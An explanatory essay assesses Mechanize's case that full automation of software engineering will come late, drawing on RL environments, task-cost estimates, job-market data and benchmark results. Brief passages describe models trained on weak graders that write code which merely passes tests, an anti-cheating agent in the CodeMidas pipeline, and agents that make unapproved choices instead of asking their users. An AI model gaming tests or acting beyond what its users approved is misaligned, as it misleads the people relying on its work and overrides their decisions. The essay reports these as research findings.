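# Mechanize's case that fully automating software engineering will take years

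## What the essay claims and what it means by full automation

Software engineering is the work of designing, building, testing and maintaining computer programs. Writing code is its most visible part, and since 2025 companies have handed much of it to coding agents, which are AI systems that can read, edit and run code. People in the field disagree about whether and when such systems will replace engineers. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, an essay published on 30 May 2025, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI will soon write the vast majority of code, but that this won't necessarily put most engineers out of work straight away, and that full automation of the profession may come surprisingly late. They attribute the delay mainly to a shortage of realistic settings in which to train models on the rest of the job.

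All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its economic effects. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, and Erdil and Barnett worked there as researchers. In April 2025 they launched a startup, Mechanize, to automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company sized its market by adding up wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Some critics soon accused Besiroglu of betraying the cause of AI safety, and others asked whether Epoch's research had been serving AI developers all along.

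Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning environments, and sells them to the leading AI laboratories, which use them to train models. By September 2025 it was working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to two sources cited in AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025), and it was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build its products. Mechanize therefore profits if the laboratories accept its founders' claim that AI lacks good environments. That is a good reason to check the argument against outside evidence, but not a reason to think it false. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) reports that a group led from the university's computer science laboratory also saw large obstacles, in July 2025, between AI that writes code and AI that engineers software on its own. The commercial interest matters most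 when judging the founders' proposed remedy, because better environments are what Mechanize sells.

### How a model learns from a task

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that scored well. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the field for Epoch AI, distinguish the environment from the task. The environment is the place where the model acts and the actions it can take there. A task is one assignment in that environment, made up of a prompt that states the goal and a grader that scores the attempt.

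Suppose an online shop's program fails to apply a discount when a customer buys two of the same item. The environment is a copy of the shop's code on an isolated computer, with tools for reading files, changing them and running programs. The prompt is an instruction to fix the discount. The grader is a set of automatic tests, one of which fails at the start because of the bug, while the others pass and must keep passing. The model tries, say, 64 times. In a few attempts it finds and fixes the faulty line, and every test passes. In the rest it changes the wrong thing or breaks the checkout page. The training algorithm compares these attempts and adjusts the model so that the successful steps become more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing because the results don't differ.

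Mechanize compares such a task to a take-home test for a job applicant. In *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, The Decoder quotes Besiroglu as saying that building the environments is "like creating a very boring video game".

### The paradox, and three milestones

Erdil and colleagues begin by observing that AI already outperforms most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet anyone who works with coding agents soon learns to keep them on a "very short leash". The agents are unreliable, lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, and handle too narrow a range of situations. This is puzzling because developers train them on more data than a person could encounter in a lifetime.

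That described the models of May 2025, and models have since come to need less supervision. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the results, so the 76% figure deserves some caution, though the improvement is hard to doubt. In its 2026 job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, Mechanize still says that models fail at the "complex, judgment-heavy parts" of the work.

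How much this matters depends on the definition of full automation, and Erdil and colleagues use a very demanding one. They consider software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. Their test is whether AI can take on nearly every responsibility that a person could carry out at a computer. Such a system would be a "drop-in remote worker", able to replace a person fully and flexibly in any remote job.

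Public discussion tends to confuse full automation with two easier milestones that fall well short of it. The first is AI writing most of the code, and the second is AI doing most engineering tasks, including design, testing and finding out why something broke.

Suppose four engineers and a product manager make booking software for medical clinics. AI now writes all their code, but the four engineers are still busy. When a chain of clinics asks for reminders that patients will not miss, a coding agent writes the whole feature in an afternoon. One engineer notices that a text message naming the clinic could reveal a patient's illness to whoever picks up the phone. Another sees that the agent has changed a table the billing system depends on. A third talks the clinics out of hourly reminders.

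A few years on, the agent asks the clinics those questions itself, plans the change to the database, tests it, releases it and repairs it when it fails at night. The company keeps one engineer, who reads the designs and takes over the two or three times a year when the agent gets stuck. AI does most of the engineering, but by the essay's standard the company has still not automated software engineering. It will have done so only when the last engineer has left, nobody remaining can read the code, and nothing has got worse as a result.

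Some companies have already passed the code-writing milestone. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The figure for September was over 90%, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界, which cites Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both companies sell AI and have reason to advertise such numbers.

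Outside the companies that build AI, the share of code written by AI is lower and much less certain. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survey by JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, put the share at 47% of new code. EconoTimes cites a 2025 survey by the code-checking company Sonar that found an average of 42%, but that figure is based on respondents' own estimates and includes code that AI "significantly assisted" as well as code it generated. Nobody has measured the industry as a whole. The essay's forecast that AI would soon write the vast majority of code has come true at the companies that build AI, and is perhaps halfway to coming true among programmers in general.

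The share of code AI writes is a poor guide to the share of work it does, and Anthropic's figures give an idea of the gap. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its AI research and development AI performs. The index sorts tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of this work in August, under human supervision. It did none of the work with full autonomy. The tasks include research as well as engineering, and Claude models did the sorting, so the index is at best a rough measure of progress toward the milestone at which AI does most engineering tasks. Still, the share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August.

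There is little evidence on whether anyone still needs engineering expertise. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to learn whether people with no formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, and acknowledges that it has no full answer yet. *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers usually progress from fixing a broken export button on request, to working out why a network slows down under load, and finally to deciding what the team should build next quarter. Claude now does well at the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic still finds a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals.

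### Compilers, web frameworks and jobs

Erdil and colleagues expect that in the short term AI will move software engineers from writing code to deciding what an application should cover, planning features, testing, and coordinating between teams, rather than replacing them. They point to two precedents. People once wrote by hand the elementary instructions that a computer's processor runs, but compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into such instructions, now produce nearly all of them. Similarly, a web developer in 2000 who wanted a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls had to write a lot of custom code. By 2025 a few lines were enough, because libraries and frameworks supply the feature ready-made. The number of employed software engineers grew over those 25 years.

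The precedents hold because those tools left certain decisions to people. A compiler translates what the programmer has specified, whether or not the specification was wise. A framework provides a scrolling feed, but someone must still decide that the page needs one. Cheaper code made more software worth building, and each new program required more of these decisions. AI agents don't have this limit, and they already make some of the decisions themselves when given a vague request. Mechanize expects AI eventually to take over the full range of engineering activities, and later the management and planning jobs that displaced engineers might move into. The analogy therefore supports a forecast about the period before that happens, but not about how long the period will last, because compilers were never developing judgment of their own.

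The comparison with compilers also makes AI look more reliable than it is. Engineers trust compilers enough that they seldom read the output, but AI-written code has not earned that trust. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told an interviewer in February 2026 that he had not edited a line by hand since November but still checked the code, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. Google's engineers must approve the code that its models write. Compilers did not create this checking work, and for now it keeps engineers employed.

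Mechanize itself is a small example. It tells applicants they will spend little time writing code, because "humans writing code is too slow", and will mostly direct agents and judge the results. It has about 35 staff and is hiring engineers.

The wider job market gives the analogy partial support. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to about $148,000. But his figures end before the agents of 2026 arrived. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, counted almost 15% more US software postings in mid-2026 than when Claude Code came out in February 2025. Postings overall fell by 7% in that period, but software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

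Figures from technology companies, the employers named in the essay's definition, are weaker. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, found that their engineering openings grew by only 2.5% over the past year, after 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024. Actual hiring has fallen every year since its 2022 peak, when US companies hired 239,000 software engineers, to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026. AI cannot be the whole explanation, since Indeed's researchers note that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to it began to fall before ChatGPT existed. These figures do not suggest that the profession is being eliminated, but they also don't look much like the long expansion that followed compilers and frameworks.

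The mix of jobs fits the essay better than the totals do. Senior roles account for 71% of the rise in software postings that Indeed measured between May 2025 and May 2026. At technology companies, openings for product managers, who decide what to build, are at their highest in nearly four years. Employment of younger developers has fallen by about 20%, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Employers seem to want people who can specify and judge work, and to have less use for those who mainly wrote what others had specified. Erdil and colleagues predicted roughly this shift, though they did not say that beginners would be the ones hurt by it.

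### First and last

Mechanize writes that software engineering may be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates. Coding is an early target because much of it splits into separate tasks that a computer can check, like the discount bug. The rest of the job is mostly general office work, such as understanding what a customer means, settling a disagreement between two teams, or weighing a quick fix against next year's maintenance. An AI that could do all this could do most other computer jobs too, so Mechanize expects AI to have taken a large share of other white-collar work before the last engineer becomes unnecessary.

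Part of this conclusion comes from the definition. If full automation of accountancy meant that no accounting firm needed anyone who understood accounts, accountancy would be automated late as well. To place engineering among the last, the essay would have to show that the part that is hard to automate is larger in engineering than in other professions, and it makes no such comparison. A company could also stop needing engineering expertise while it still needed people at computers to sell, negotiate or decide what is worth making, yet the essay treats the end of engineering expertise and the arrival of a drop-in remote worker as nearly the same event. If engineering expertise can become unnecessary before a drop-in remote worker exists, engineers could be replaced a good deal earlier than the essay suggests.

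Cherny expects something like this. In the same interview, he predicted that the title of software engineer would start to disappear by the end of 2026, as everyone became a "builder" who codes through AI. He also predicted that in a year or two it would no longer matter whether engineers understood the underlying principles. The forecast about the title looks premature, since technology companies are still advertising slightly more engineering jobs than a year earlier. The forecast about understanding, which runs until early 2028, is close to the essay's own standard for full automation.

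Erdil and colleagues expect the automation of coding "soon" and of the whole profession "surprisingly late", but they give no year for either. The Decoder attributes estimates of one to three decades to Mechanize's founders, but those estimates concern the automation of computer work in general.

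## Why training environments are said to be the bottleneck

Erdil and the other founders of Mechanize concede that today's learning algorithms are far less efficient than the human brain. Sceptics of deep learning, the technique behind current models, take this as a sign that the whole approach will fail. The founders think developers haven't supplied the right data yet.

Mechanize's argument relies on what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". Over several decades, methods that used enormous computing power to search and learn kept outperforming programs built around researchers' own ideas. Pretraining is the best-known case. A model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet, and in doing so picks up abilities that nobody designed, such as learning a new task from a few examples.

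Internet text was free and plentiful, and it was enough for models to master language, but Mechanize's founders think it was not enough to produce reliable agents. Their view is plausible because a public code repository contains the finished fix but seldom records the two days an engineer spent pursuing the wrong cause. The founders compare the situation in 2025 to training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on all the text that existed in 1980, which would have been too little even with enough computers.

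Models trained with RL tend to do well on the tasks they practised and poorly on others, which the founders call "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". The two problems overlap, because the amount of data a model needs depends on how well its algorithm learns. An engineer with ten years' experience has worked about 20,000 hours, while the founders want to give models something like 88 million hours of practice. An algorithm that could learn from as little practice as people need would end the data shortage.

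Their claim makes more sense as a bet that the field will find more data sooner than it finds such an algorithm. The record gives the bet some support. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that lifted AI far above its trend: deep learning at substantial scale and, possibly, large-scale pretraining. Both consisted largely of scaling up. But at a rate of one per decade, another breakthrough soon would not be very surprising.

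### Copy, practise, then learn on the job

The founders expect training to begin with imitation. For the clinics' booking software, a model would train on records of engineers planning features, changing the database and answering the clinics' questions. It would then succeed at least some of the time, which would give RL successful behaviour to strengthen. Next it would practise in a simulated company, where more computing power leads to more skill. Eventually it would learn from its successes and failures at real clinics, as a new employee does, without anyone building a grader for each assignment.

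The founders see the shortage in the middle stage. In May 2025 they compared a typical environment to learning to be an engineer with no internet access and at most one or two colleagues. Even the standard connection to Slack, the office messaging program, lacked search and notifications. More than a year later, the social side of work was still mostly missing. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody reports that most people say 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people. He guesses that about 1% of AI tests measure this kind of work. Foody runs Mercor, which sells training data made by experts, so he has the same commercial interest in the gap as Mechanize.

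The founders expect to eventually stop needing a separate environment for each skill. They base this on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model and then trained it again for each use. GPT-3 was trained on so much text that it could often handle a new task after seeing a few examples. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that training across thousands of diverse environments will give agents the same ability. The plan depends on this, because if skills did not transfer between environments, laboratories would have to rebuild every office job piece by piece and start again whenever a job changed.

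### Rebuilding existing software

Mechanize's founders doubt that anyone can write enough RL tasks from scratch, just as nobody could have written all of GPT-3's training text specifically for that purpose. They propose using existing software instead, much as pretraining used existing text. They call this replication training.

Each task has a detailed specification and a reference implementation, which is a working version of the program. The model reads the specification and must write a program that behaves identically to the reference. If the program is a small tool that encrypts files, for example, the grader runs both versions on the same files and passwords, and the attempt fails if any output differs. Barnett and colleagues would start with tools like this and go on to websites, professional software and games. To write a tool of 10,000 lines, the model would have to follow instructions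 exactly, catch its own earlier mistakes and maintain the quality of its work throughout a project that might take people a month.

The founders concede that writing tests thorough enough to establish identical behaviour takes a lot of engineering, and that engineers seldom copy a program exactly except when they move it to another system or replace an old one. They also doubt that replication training would automate all labour. They expect it to yield models that can finish complex projects from a precise design, but not necessarily models that can manage people or plan outside narrow software domains. The clinics never had a precise design, so the engineers had to work out what the reminders should do, a step that must be finished before replication training starts.

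### Ten thousand years of practice

The founders' estimate of how much practice RL will need starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to work through them, or just under six years without a break. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Barnett and colleagues raise that a thousandfold, to 6 × 10²⁶, to match what leading laboratories use for pretraining. Increasing the tasks by the same factor turns six years of work into 6,000 years, which they round up to 10,000 as the likely order of magnitude.

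Mechanize likens this to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, each estimated at roughly 10,000 years of human work. The comparison probably understates the work the plan requires. Such estimates normally count working years of about 2,000 hours, whereas the six-year figure for DeepSeek's problems assumes work day and night. Ten thousand continuous years is 87.6 million hours, or nearly 44,000 working years.

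The result also depends on how often a laboratory reuses each task. The computing power for a training run is roughly

C = H × k × G × E

where H is the hours of distinct tasks, k the operations per task-hour in one attempt, G the number of attempts each time a task comes up, and E the number of times the laboratory goes through the whole set. Barnett and colleagues keep k, G and E as they were for DeepSeek-R1, so H has to grow a thousandfold. If a laboratory made ten times as many attempts at each task, 600 years of tasks would absorb the same computing power. If it made half as many, it would need 12,000. The founders admit they have little data on this. Reuse has a ceiling too: one of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time.

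A more basic limit is that the calculation only gives the amount of practice that would use up a certain amount of computing power. It doesn't establish that 10,000 years of practice, or any other amount, would produce the skill needed to replace an engineer.

### What a task costs

Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the founders argued that a laboratory would be foolish to spend $2,400 on computing power for a model to practise a task and only $100 on the task itself (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They valued computing power at the price customers paid for xAI's Grok 4 model, which was $15 per million tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces. In their experience an attempt at an advanced task already ran to about 100,000 tokens, and lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000. At that length one attempt costs $7.50, a group of 64 attempts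 costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

The founders treat $15 as the true cost because the laboratory could have sold the same computing power to customers. That holds only if customers would have bought all of it. If the real cost is a third of the listed price, an attempt costs $2.50, a run $160 and five runs $800. Foody describes a run that falls between the two estimates. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing power, or $278 a task. So the founders' figure for a single run is on the high side but reasonable. Their further claim that spending on tasks should rise in proportion to spending on computing power is weaker. Training requires both, so it is wasteful to spend too little on either, but that doesn't establish what the ratio should be.

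They predicted from this reasoning in August 2025 that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. The people Barber and Denain interviewed some months later mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000, and said $20,000 was possible but rare. Foody gives $2,000 as an example of a current price and a range of $50 to $10,000. The forecast therefore seems right for more elaborate tasks but too high for typical ones, though the most recent figures come from a seller.

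The market has grown quickly. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling environments. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of Slack can cost $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and exclusive rights multiply prices four- or fivefold. Anthropic has discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers, probably to turn environments into a commodity and push prices down, which would hurt Mechanize.

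At $2,000 a task, the cost of 10,000 continuous years of practice depends almost entirely on how long the tasks are.

| Human time per task | Tasks needed | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87.6 million | $175 billion |
| 10 hours | 8.8 million | $17.5 billion |
| 40 hours | 2.2 million | $4.4 billion |

The largest laboratories could afford the cost in the bottom row over a few years. OpenAI alone expected to spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Tenfold reuse would cut every figure in the table to a tenth. But long tasks cost more to make, and Foody says in Sequoia Capital's transcript that developers still mostly don't train agents on tasks that take more than ten hours.

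Labour may be scarcer than money. At Mechanize, one engineer takes about a week to make a task, and most of that time goes into making the grader fair and hard to fool. At that pace, making 2.2 million tasks would keep about 44,000 engineers busy for a year. If the company pays the $500,000 salaries it was offering in 2025, each task costs it nearly $10,000 in wages, so it must charge far more than $2,000 or sell the same task several times. Other suppliers told Barber and Denain much the same, saying they can find experts but struggle to check the work of so many.

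### Cheap tasks or good ones

In June 2025 the founders wanted to use replication training to turn the world's existing software into practice material on a vast scale. In August they predicted that laboratories would move away from tasks that computers or low-paid contractors mass-produce, and toward tasks that experts craft over months. The two positions are partly compatible, because a program that people wrote for a purpose makes a richer task than a random puzzle, and a few very long replication tasks supply as many hours as a large number of short ones. Still, the process they described in August takes more labour, while replication training was attractive because so much of the work had already been done. Mechanize's own practice is closer to the August position. Its engineers make tasks one at a time, some with simulated colleagues whom the model has to consult, though AI already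 does part of the work.

Other developers still mass-produce tasks and discard most of them. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that reduced 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub to 21,336 usable tasks, under 5%. DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, on 24,667 coding tasks from the same site.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and several universities, provides the most informative test. AI agents find a working feature in a codebase, remove it, and write a description of what it did. Other agents write tests by running the original code and recording the results. The model in training must then rebuild the feature. This is replication training on part of a program instead of the whole, and the rebuilt feature must behave identically to the original only where the description calls for it.

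Much of the effort goes into rejecting bad tasks. The tests must fail twice on the code with the feature missing and pass four times with the original code restored. One agent tries to cheat by searching for leftover copies of the answer. Another reviews four attempted solutions, looking for correct work that failed or wrong work that passed. Finally, a leading model attempts the task several times, and the task is kept only if some attempts succeed and some fail. Ye and colleagues ended up with 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages.

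They used these to train Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5, which made 32 attempts at each task. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a test of repairing software, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild whole programs, the share of tasks it nearly solved rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. None of the test tasks appeared in the training set.

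The comparison between training sets bears on the founders' conflicting claims. The model scored 17.6% on DeepSWE after training on 1,000 filtered tasks, 19.1% with 3,000, and 21.7% with all 5,545. About 8,000 unfiltered tasks gave only 17.1%, slightly less than 1,000 filtered ones, which supports the founders' August claim that poor tasks waste computing power. Adding more filtered tasks also helped, though the first 1,000 raised the score more than all the rest together. But agents made the filtered tasks, which counts against the claim that quality requires months of expert labour.

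Foody argues that experts should remain necessary because a model can't reliably grade work beyond its own ability. He allows exceptions in code, and CodeMidas shows why. The original program already contains the right answer, so the agents that write the tests don't need to be able to produce it. This doesn't help when there is no original program, as when an engineer must decide what a new product should do. The CodeMidas tasks are also much smaller than the month-long projects Barnett and colleagues had in mind. Half of the original solutions change 142 lines or fewer.

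### Does the practice carry over?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes a problem that better tasks alone wouldn't solve. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, worth about three bits of information late in the process. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, it gets at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. By the founders' numbers, 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each use 32 million tokens in total and yield at most 64 bits. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would yield nearly 100 million bits. If only one of the 64 attempts succeeds, together they yield about seven bits.

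Mechanize infers that RL will produce deep but narrow skills. It notes that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained programs to play Atari games far better than people but found that learning one game usually interfered with learning another. In Mechanize's view, pretraining gave models broad abilities, and the more developers rely on RL, the more progress will be limited to the skills they choose to train.

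The number of bits a model learns from is a poor measure of their usefulness, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges. Much of what a model learns from the internet is the exact wording of hasty comments, whereas learning that a repair worked is nearly always useful. A pretrained model can also already perform many of the steps, so a little feedback about which habits to keep may change its behaviour a great deal. For example, one full pass through CodeMidas's tasks yields at most 22 kilobytes of pass-or-fail information, yet the training doubled the model's score on DeepSWE. Graders can also give partial credit. Scarce feedback is a stronger objection when the work is long, since a month-long project may still end in a single verdict, and the founders most want models to learn long work.

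The evidence on breadth favours the founders, within limits. MiMo-V2.5 improved at five kinds of software test after practising one kind of task. It also learned habits that apply generally, and by the end of training it looked at the code about 40 times before its first change, up from 27. Training on Mercor's 1,800 tasks raised GLM 4.7's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, and Foody reports that the gains extended to tests of office work in other formats. However, one supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other skills, and none of these results shows that practice at coding teaches a model to find out what a customer wants. As the founders would point out, nobody has yet trained on thousands of truly varied environments, so their central prediction remains untested.

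Even if they are right, better environments might not bring a sudden jump in ability. Redwood Research argued in September 2025 that laboratories had already been improving their environments, and that this had produced a good part of recent progress. Further improvement would then keep progress on its existing trend rather than speed it up. Redwood also guessed that AI might need about three more years before it could build new kinds of high-quality environments mostly by itself. In CodeMidas, which appeared a year later, people still designed the process but agents built the tasks, so the shortage of environments for ordinary coding practice may ease sooner than either Redwood or Mechanize expected.

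## Long projects, large contexts and work that is hard to grade

Even plentiful coding practice might not fix the weaknesses that appear when a project lasts for months. Erdil and colleagues name three: agents are unreliable, use long contexts poorly, and can act on their own in too few situations. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, including code, instructions and its own earlier work. These weaknesses matter little for the online shop's discount bug, because the job is short, the relevant code fits easily into the context, and a test shows when the agent has finished.

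### Errors over a hundred steps

Take a job of 100 steps in which any mistake left in place ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps its chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Human engineers also make mistakes constantly, yet they finish large programs because they find most of those mistakes and repair them. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step, d the share of mistakes the agent catches and repairs, and n the number of steps, the chance of success is

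P = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step (e) and 90% of mistakes caught (d), the agent completes the 100 steps 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps its success rate falls to 37%, the same as for 100 steps with no mistakes caught. Catching nine mistakes in ten therefore lets the agent take on a project up to ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a mistake the agent misses once is never caught. An agent that reruns a large set of tests after every change can discover at step 60 a fault it introduced at step 40. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, thinks this explains why agents do so well on very large tasks that are easy to check. An agent good enough at noticing and undoing its mistakes could keep going indefinitely. The limit would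 then come from mistakes that no test reveals. In the clinics' booking software, a test can easily catch two patients booked into the same slot, but it won't catch a reminder that reveals a patient's illness unless somebody has already thought of that danger.

The formula is also too optimistic, since it assumes mistakes are independent. If in the first week the agent misunderstands what the clinics want, most of its later steps will be wrong for the same reason.

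### What an engineer remembers

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a programmer who helped create what became Google Docs lists some of what an engineer gains, besides code, from finishing one part of a large project: a better understanding of the problem, a convenient way to test that kind of operation, and small doubts that may eventually add up to a reason to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then forgets it, none of this carries over to the next part.

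The same programmer compares two projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for finding faults in complex web applications, took about 100 person-years. Its senior engineers would read through a month of operational problems, spot a pattern, and make one change that removed a whole category of them. They needed years of experience with the system to know which changes were safe. Second Thoughts infers that an AI that can handle one-year projects will still struggle with much larger ones. Two projects are thin evidence for a general rule, but they do show that the larger one mostly required different kinds of work, not just more of the same.

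Written notes are the usual substitute for this kind of memory. When a user corrects a coding agent, the agent may record the lesson in a file and read it next time. Erdil is unimpressed with this approach, and in Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion from 2026, he borrows a comparison with teaching the saxophone by letting each beginner fail once and leave written advice for the next. Many companies now build large collections of documents for their agents to consult, but people have to correct them whenever the software changes.

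Notes also fail to override habits that models acquire in training. Agents often run a ten-minute command, keep only the last ten lines of its output, find that they need something else, and run the whole command again. Erdil finds that telling them not to do this works for a few turns before the habit returns. He thinks this happens because training put pressure on models to save context space but little pressure to save time.

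Larger contexts have helped more. When models could take in about 200,000 tokens, Erdil constantly saw them use up their context exploring the code before they had done any useful work. This happens less now that some models can take in a million tokens. But an agent still has to read up on a project again for each new task, whereas someone who has worked at a company for six months can usually start right away.

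Developers can also divide a project among a team of agents, so that no single context has to hold all of it. Greenblatt wrote a program to direct such teams, and he suggests having several AIs write tests so that something one agent overlooks doesn't spoil the result. But dividing a project also spreads the lessons from it across more agents.

Private company code can be used to test some of this, because a model can't have learned it from the internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in codebases licensed from real businesses, including work on billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Over 640 scored runs, the best entrant, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks is a small sample, and without a score for an engineer new to the same code, it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from missing context.

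### Acting without being told

The third weakness, narrow agency, would remain even if an agent wrote perfect code and remembered everything. When it launched, Mechanize described ordinary jobs as including coordinating with other people and changing priorities when obstacles and interruptions arise. It now builds some tasks around one such failure, in which an agent given an ambiguous instruction makes a choice its users would not have approved when it should have asked them. In a long project, other work soon depends on that choice.

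Sometimes a project's goal has to change, and an agent that faithfully carried out the original plan would build the wrong product. Midway through Scalyr's development, its largest customer left, and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, its leaders decided that their real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product. They then spent several years rebuilding around it.

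### What tests miss

RL can strengthen only behaviour that a grader can detect. Erdil and colleagues note that it is easy to check code against a thorough set of existing tests, but much harder to judge whether the code is maintainable, whether it serves a customer who can't say exactly what they want, or whether the agent has avoided "trapdoor decisions", which are hard to reverse.

A test can confirm that the clinics' software sends reminders at nine in the morning, but engineers learn whether the code is maintainable only when they have to change someone else's work. An accurate grader would therefore have to include months of later changes. For example, a database that allows each patient only one clinic passes every test until a patient visits a second branch, and by then thousands of records depend on the design.

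Vague requests are hard to grade for a different reason. An exact test checks for a specific answer, so it may reject good work unless the prompt gives that answer, and then the request is no longer vague. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* found this fault in public coding tests. Programmers had written the tests to check one particular change, so the tests could be too strict for other solutions to the same problem.

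Mechanize combines two imperfect grading methods. Automatic tests are reliable but require the prompt to specify everything. An AI judge with a rubric can accept a wider range of solutions but may grade the same work differently the next time. Simulated customers don't solve the problem yet, because AI-simulated users tend to do the same few predictable things, while real people do things like accidentally pasting an entire document into a password box.

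Training with a weak grader can also give models bad habits. Erdil often sees models build a pop-up window that closes and loses the user's text if the mouse drifts outside the window while the user is selecting text. Ordinary tests open the window, enter text and save it, so they miss the fault. In Mechanize's view, training against such tests has taught models to write code that merely passes simple tests, and explicit instructions do little to change this.

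In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) use the example of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's servers and networks running. Besides working under controlled conditions, the system must survive the failure of any one part, cope with growing traffic, resist attack, and keep settings consistent across machines. Some of this is easier to grade than the example suggests, since a grader can switch off a server or multiply the traffic and see whether the service stays up. Security is harder to grade because, as Erdil points out, ten hours without finding a flaw is poor evidence about what an attacker could find in 10,000 hours.

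Besiroglu and colleagues predicted in July 2025 that current methods would let AI prove theorems and solve hard puzzles, but would not be enough for open-ended work. The prediction about theorems and puzzles has come true. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Much of the evidence from software also fits what they predicted about open-ended work, because results there depend heavily on how easily someone can check the work.

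### Large jobs that a computer can check

Greenblatt gave agents two software projects whose results were easy to check and which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures and tools, then left the agents largely alone. They completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one, they beat or nearly beat a large proprietary program in some respects but failed to match it in others, and their version had bugs and lacked features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

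Code quality was low, though Greenblatt later found methods he thinks would have made it mostly acceptable. The agents also chose poor priorities and tended to stop before attempting serious improvements, so he had to nudge them to continue. These bad choices did not ruin the projects, because the agents could keep testing and revising. The trials can't establish a success rate because there were only two, and Greenblatt judged them himself and did not disclose the tasks. Even by his most generous figures, the agents did about a third of the human work he thought a project required.

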